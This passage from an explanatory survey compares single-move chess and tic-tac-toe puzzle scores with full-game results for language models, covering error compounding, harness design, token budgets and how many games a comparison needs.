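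Ross and colleagues also give an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which errors compound. A program predicts a sequence in which each item has two possible values and depends on the one before. A mistake makes all later predictions wrong until a second mistake corrects them. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item, it averages one mistake in 100 steps. When it is given its own previous prediction instead, it averages about 29.

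#### When only the final result counts

The bound is much smaller in chess because a player gets one result at the end rather than a penalty at every move. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a version in which the possible loss is *e* × *T* × *R*, where *R* is the range of the total score. With one point for a win and none for a loss, *R* is 1. The chance of ever departing from the expert's choices is at most *eT*, and a player who departs from them can lose at most one point.

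In a 40-move game, a player who differs from a perfect expert on 1% of moves could therefore lose at most 0.4 points on average. At an error rate of 2.5%, the bound reaches a full point and no longer guarantees anything. Language models miss the best move far more often than that, so the bound can't show that a model with a good single-move score will win.

Foster and colleagues also argue that the quadratic growth is less typical than people had thought. They trained programs to imitate experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and scaled the total reward so that longer runs were not worth more. The gap between program and expert did not grow as the runs got longer.

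#### When a player can recover

Errors also add up more slowly when a player can repair them. Ross and colleagues show that if one mistake adds at most *u* to the total penalty when the expert takes over afterwards, the program's extra penalty is at most *u* × *e* × *T*, where *e* must be measured on positions the program itself reaches. In the Tower of Hanoi, *u* is at most two moves, but in Checkers Jumping a single wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

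In DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, the program plays, an expert marks the right move in every position the program reached, and the program trains on all the positions collected so far. A test could likewise score a model on positions from its own games. Kolasani and colleagues come close to this by scoring whole games move by move.

### From single positions to whole games of tic-tac-toe

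Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on single tic-tac-toe positions and then had it play whole games. They used a program that had computed the best moves in all 5,478 positions that can arise in the game. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for legal moves, best moves and correctly formatted answers. After training, the model gave a best move in 77.1% of positions that were not in its training data.

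The model then played against a mix of leading models and other small ones. An illegal or unreadable move lost the game at once.

| | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 154 | 160 |
| Forfeits | 0 | 121 |
| Rating | 1525 | 1287 |
| Optimal moves in completed games | 77% | Not measurable |
| Draws against one fast commercial model | 16 of 16 | 0 |

Nagar and Tan conclude that training on single moves transfers directly to whole games. Their trained tic-tac-toe model was about as accurate in games as on single positions, which supports this conclusion. But tic-tac-toe makes this transfer easy. The training data included about 80% of all possible positions, and every other position was a rotation or reflection of one in the data. The model's own moves could therefore hardly lead to unfamiliar positions, whereas in chess they soon would.

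#### How much of the gain is legality?

The fall in forfeits could account for the whole gain in rating. Under the usual Elo formula, a player whose rating is *D* points higher has an expected score of

```
1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))
```

The trained model's lead of 238 points corresponds to an expected score of about 80%. If two players chose moves equally well but one forfeited 76% of its games, as the untrained model did, the other would win those games and half of the rest, for a score of 88%.

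However, a forfeit doesn't change the result of a game that the player would have lost anyway. The trained model lost 84 games without forfeiting, all to stronger models, and the untrained model would probably have lost to the same opponents even with legal moves. The ratings therefore don't show how much of the gain came from legality. They are also rough, because they depend on the order of the games and because X always moved first.

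Other results show that the model learned more than how to avoid illegal moves. Nagar and Tan compared it with a player who chooses legal moves at random:

| Legal moves in the position | Trained model's accuracy | Random legal play |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 83.1% | 76.0% |
| Five or more | 63.6% | 39.2% |

The model beats random play in both rows. Its score is higher on the nearly full boards in the first row, where almost any move is right. But it achieved 30% of the possible improvement over random play in that row, compared with 40% in the second.

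The same comparison makes a rate of 77% optimal moves in games look less impressive. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe is optimal, so X's first move always counts as optimal.

Before training, the main problem seems to have been illegal moves. When Nagar and Tan forced untrained models to answer in the right format, the models gave a best move only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time. Choosing legal moves at random would find a best move far more often, so the models were probably naming illegal moves in most positions.

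A simple experiment could separate the two effects. The untrained model would play its games again, but the harness would replace each illegal move with a random legal one. Any lead the trained model still had would come from choosing better moves.

#### Similar games in a small sample

The 16 draws in a row are surprising for a model that makes a mistake on 23% of its moves. If its mistakes came at random, it would play four optimal moves in a row only about 35% of the time. Its opponent may have failed to punish some mistakes. Or both players may have tended to repeat their choices, so that the 16 games included only a few different ones. If so, the result shows that the model can draw those games, but not that it can reliably draw against this opponent.

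### Draws instead of wins

A model can play legal chess for a whole game and still not win. In LLM CHESS, Qwen2.5-Max never forfeited, but it drew 29 of its 30 games against an opponent that moved at random and lost the other. Its games lasted 197 half-moves on average, so nearly all of them must have run to the 200 half-move limit or close to it. GPT-4o drew 27 games, lost two and won one.

These draws show that a test of legality wouldn't reveal that a model can't finish a game. They don't prove that the models' individual moves were good, because Kolasani and colleagues don't report move quality for either model. They do report it for GPT-4.1-mini, another non-reasoning model, which blundered on 31.3% of its moves and found Stockfish's top choice on only 4.1%.

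A model can win games without often finding the best move. At its low-effort setting, o4-mini chose Stockfish's top move only 10.8% of the time but scored 73.3% against an opponent that moves at random. Many different moves keep a winning position against such an opponent, so a test that accepts only one answer is much stricter than the game.

#### A strong network that could fail to finish

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is a clearer example of good moves not leading to wins. The largest version played every move correctly in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. In fast games on Lichess, it had a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Yet it sometimes failed to win from winning positions because it did not stick to one winning line.

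The network switched from one plan to another in positions where many moves win. A puzzle needs a single best move, so puzzle collections leave out these positions and could not reveal this weakness.

The opponent also affects how much this weakness hurts the network's results. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network's rating was higher against people partly because people tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on. They also suggest that Lichess ratings for people and for programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

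The ratings may also overstate how well the network played on its own, because Stockfish helped it finish some won games. It had no such help on the puzzles.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. The entrants included parts of the chess programs Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero.

| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Small network by Ruoss and colleagues | 88.9% | 2025 |
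| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Large network by Ruoss and colleagues | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's position-scoring network, no search | 95.9% | 2418 |
| AlphaZero with search | 95.6% | 2470 |

Among Ruoss and colleagues' own networks, those with higher puzzle scores also had higher ratings, but puzzle scores were a much less reliable guide to ratings across different kinds of player. The small network and Leela's move-choosing network solved almost the same share of puzzles, but Leela's was rated 267 points higher, so it should score about 82% in games between them. One possible reason is that the Leela and AlphaZero programs could see the earlier moves, which helps a player avoid draws by repetition.

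### Puzzle scores and game ratings for the same models

Together, two 2026 papers provide puzzle scores and game ratings for the same four commercial language models. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave models 900 chess puzzles and scored only the first move. In Game Arena, Google DeepMind had each pair of models play 40 full games and set the weakest model's rating to zero.

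| Model | All puzzles | Beginner puzzles | Expert puzzles | Game Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 88% | 44% | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.8% | 65% | 19% | 1297 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 32% | 11% | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 33% | 11% | 122 |

The four models rank in the same order in both tests. This would happen by chance about one time in 24, so it is modest evidence that puzzle scores predict rank in full games.

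The size of a model's lead on puzzles does not match the size of its lead in game ratings. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by 35 points on puzzles but by only 28 rating points, which gives it an expected score of 54% in games between them. Gemini 3 Flash leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 15 points on puzzles but by 1,108 rating points, which gives it an expected score above 99%.

Scores on the beginner puzzles fit the ratings somewhat better. On these puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scores closer to Gemini 3 Pro than to the Claude models, while on the expert puzzles it scores closer to the Claude models. Games between players of this standard may depend mostly on simple tactics and rarely on skill at hard puzzles. This is no more than a plausible guess, since there were only four models and 100 puzzles at each level.

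Differences between the two harnesses could also explain much of the mismatch. Tang and colleagues' prompts listed the legal moves and the square of each piece. Game Arena gave the FEN and the full game in PGN but no legal moves, and a model lost the game after four invalid attempts on one turn. If the Claude models often tried illegal moves, they would have lost many games for a reason the puzzles could not measure. The models may also have reasoned for different lengths of time, because Tang and colleagues turned on reasoning wherever they could, while Game Arena used each provider's default settings.

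Some of these problems disappear when the same harness runs both tests. When the prompt in Liu and colleagues' move-selection task showed the board but not the legal moves, o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking chose top-three moves most often. The same three models had the highest ratings in whole games. Among the models without reasoning, GPT-4.1 did best on single moves and was one of the two strongest in whole games.

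#### How well puzzles predict human ratings

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test of 100 isolated positions, also includes results for people. Five players each answered 20 puzzles, but one accidentally saw a solution, so only 19 of that player's answers counted.

| Player's rating | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (online) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

The player rated 2035 did as well as the one rated 2400 and better than the one rated 2265. But with 20 puzzles, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so even the 25-point gap between the players rated 2035 and 2265 could be due to chance.

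Epoch AI's choice of positions is another reason not to expect single-move scores to match full-game results closely. A program plays six random moves for each side and then has Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It keeps positions with a single best move that Stockfish missed, and discards those where the answer is an obvious capture. The test therefore can't show how often a model would reach such positions in its own games. Asking for the single best move also hints that there is something to find, and a player in a game never gets that hint.

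### What a fair comparison needs

To find out why two formats give different results, researchers have to change one of the four design choices at a time. The table shows what to vary for some of the questions in this field.

| Question | The only thing to change |
|---|---|
| Does the history help? | Whether the prompt includes the earlier moves |
| Does tracking the position do harm? | Whether the harness shows the current board |
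| Does it help to give one move per call? | The number of moves per call |
| Are a model's own positions harder for it? | Whether the positions come from its own games or another player's |
| How much do illegal moves cost? | Whether an illegal move loses the game or the harness replaces it |

Everything else has to match, including how the board is drawn, the list of legal moves, the number of retries and the wording of error messages. For the third question, the model should also have to keep track of the position itself when it gives one move per call, because the harness can't show it the board between moves when it writes out a whole solution.

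The games should also be set up the same way for every model. Li and colleagues have each model play fixed opponents equally often from each side, and they use the same 32 random seeds for every pairing so that all models get the same cards and other chance events. Google DeepMind deals each sequence of poker hands twice and swaps the players' seats and cards the second time. In one version of its chess contest, each game starts from one of 20 popular openings, which makes repeated games less likely.

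#### Equal tokens

A model that can write more before each move may do better for that reason alone. Epoch AI allows up to a million output tokens for a single puzzle, while Liu and colleagues allow reasoning models 16,384 per reply in their games. Any difference between scores on these two tests would partly reflect the different token limits.

*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with "isotoken evaluation", which keeps the total number of tokens fixed and varies only the number of turns. It tests pairs of models on cooperative games in which each player has information the other lacks. In one game, each player sees a different position from the same chess game, and together they must work out which came first. Each player can write up to 128 tokens in total. With two turns, each player writes one message of up to 128 tokens, and with 16 turns, each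 writes eight messages of up to 16.

Extra turns rarely helped, and they lowered the score in games where one player had to identify the other's picture. More turns should never lower the score, because the players could split one long message into pieces. The models often stopped early. In one of the picture games, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could use 16. Equal budgets therefore don't guarantee equal token use, and researchers should report both the budget and the number of tokens used.

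To compare formats in games such as chess, the method would have to count the tokens that models spend on private reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues leave these tokens out because they want to match how much the players communicate, not how much they compute. But in chess, nearly all of the work is in the reasoning. With a budget of 40,000 tokens for 40 moves, for example, a model would get 1,000 tokens per move, including its reasoning.

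The argument that extra turns can't hurt also assumes that the model can see what it wrote earlier. In play with history, it can if the prompt includes its earlier reasoning. In memoryless play, it can't build on work from earlier calls, so splitting the budget can lower its score. To tell whether the split or the missing memory caused a lower score, researchers need a third condition that keeps the same split but includes the earlier reasoning in the prompt.

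### How many games a comparison takes

Even a well-designed comparison needs enough games. Suppose that each format has a win rate near *p*, there are no draws, and the model plays *n* games in each. The difference between the two observed win rates then has a standard error of

```
sqrt( 2 * p * (1-p) / n )
```

To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Chance will make it smaller than the true difference about half the time. To pass the threshold in 80% of experiments, the true difference *d* has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in all. This gives

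```
d = 2.80 * sqrt( 2 * p * (1-p) / n )

n = 2 * p * (1-p) * 2.80^2 / d^2
```

For a difference of five percentage points near a win rate of 50%, *n* is about 1,570 games in each format. Because *d* is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of games needed.

| True difference in win rate | Games needed in each format |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 100 |
| 10 points | About 390 |
| 5 points | About 1,570 |
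| 2 points | About 9,800 |

Published tests are often much smaller. LLM CHESS uses 30 games per setting. With that many games and scores near 50%, two settings would have to differ by about 36 percentage points for an experiment to detect the difference 80% of the time. With 40 games per setting, they would have to differ by 31 points.

Draws reduce the number of games needed, because a draw's half point is close to the average score. If half the games are draws and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, about 785 games per format are enough to detect a five-point difference in score. Win rates near 0% or 100% also vary less than those near 50%.

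Single positions also make it easier to compare the two formats, because a model can answer the same ones in both. Only the positions it gets right in one format and wrong in the other affect the comparison. If a fifth of the positions are like this, 1,000 are enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points. Games can start from the same openings, but they soon diverge, so matching them helps less.

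The formula also assumes that the games are independent. If a model at a low temperature plays the same game ten times, the ten results provide little more information than one. Forty moves from one game aren't independent observations either, because one early mistake can affect all the moves after it. Google DeepMind allows for this in poker by treating each run of 100 hands as a unit when it calculates the margin of error.

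Full games use far more tokens, which explains why so many researchers test single moves instead. At o4-mini's high-effort rate of about 5,700 tokens per move, 1,570 games of 40 moves would take about 360 million tokens in each format. The same number of single positions would take about nine million.
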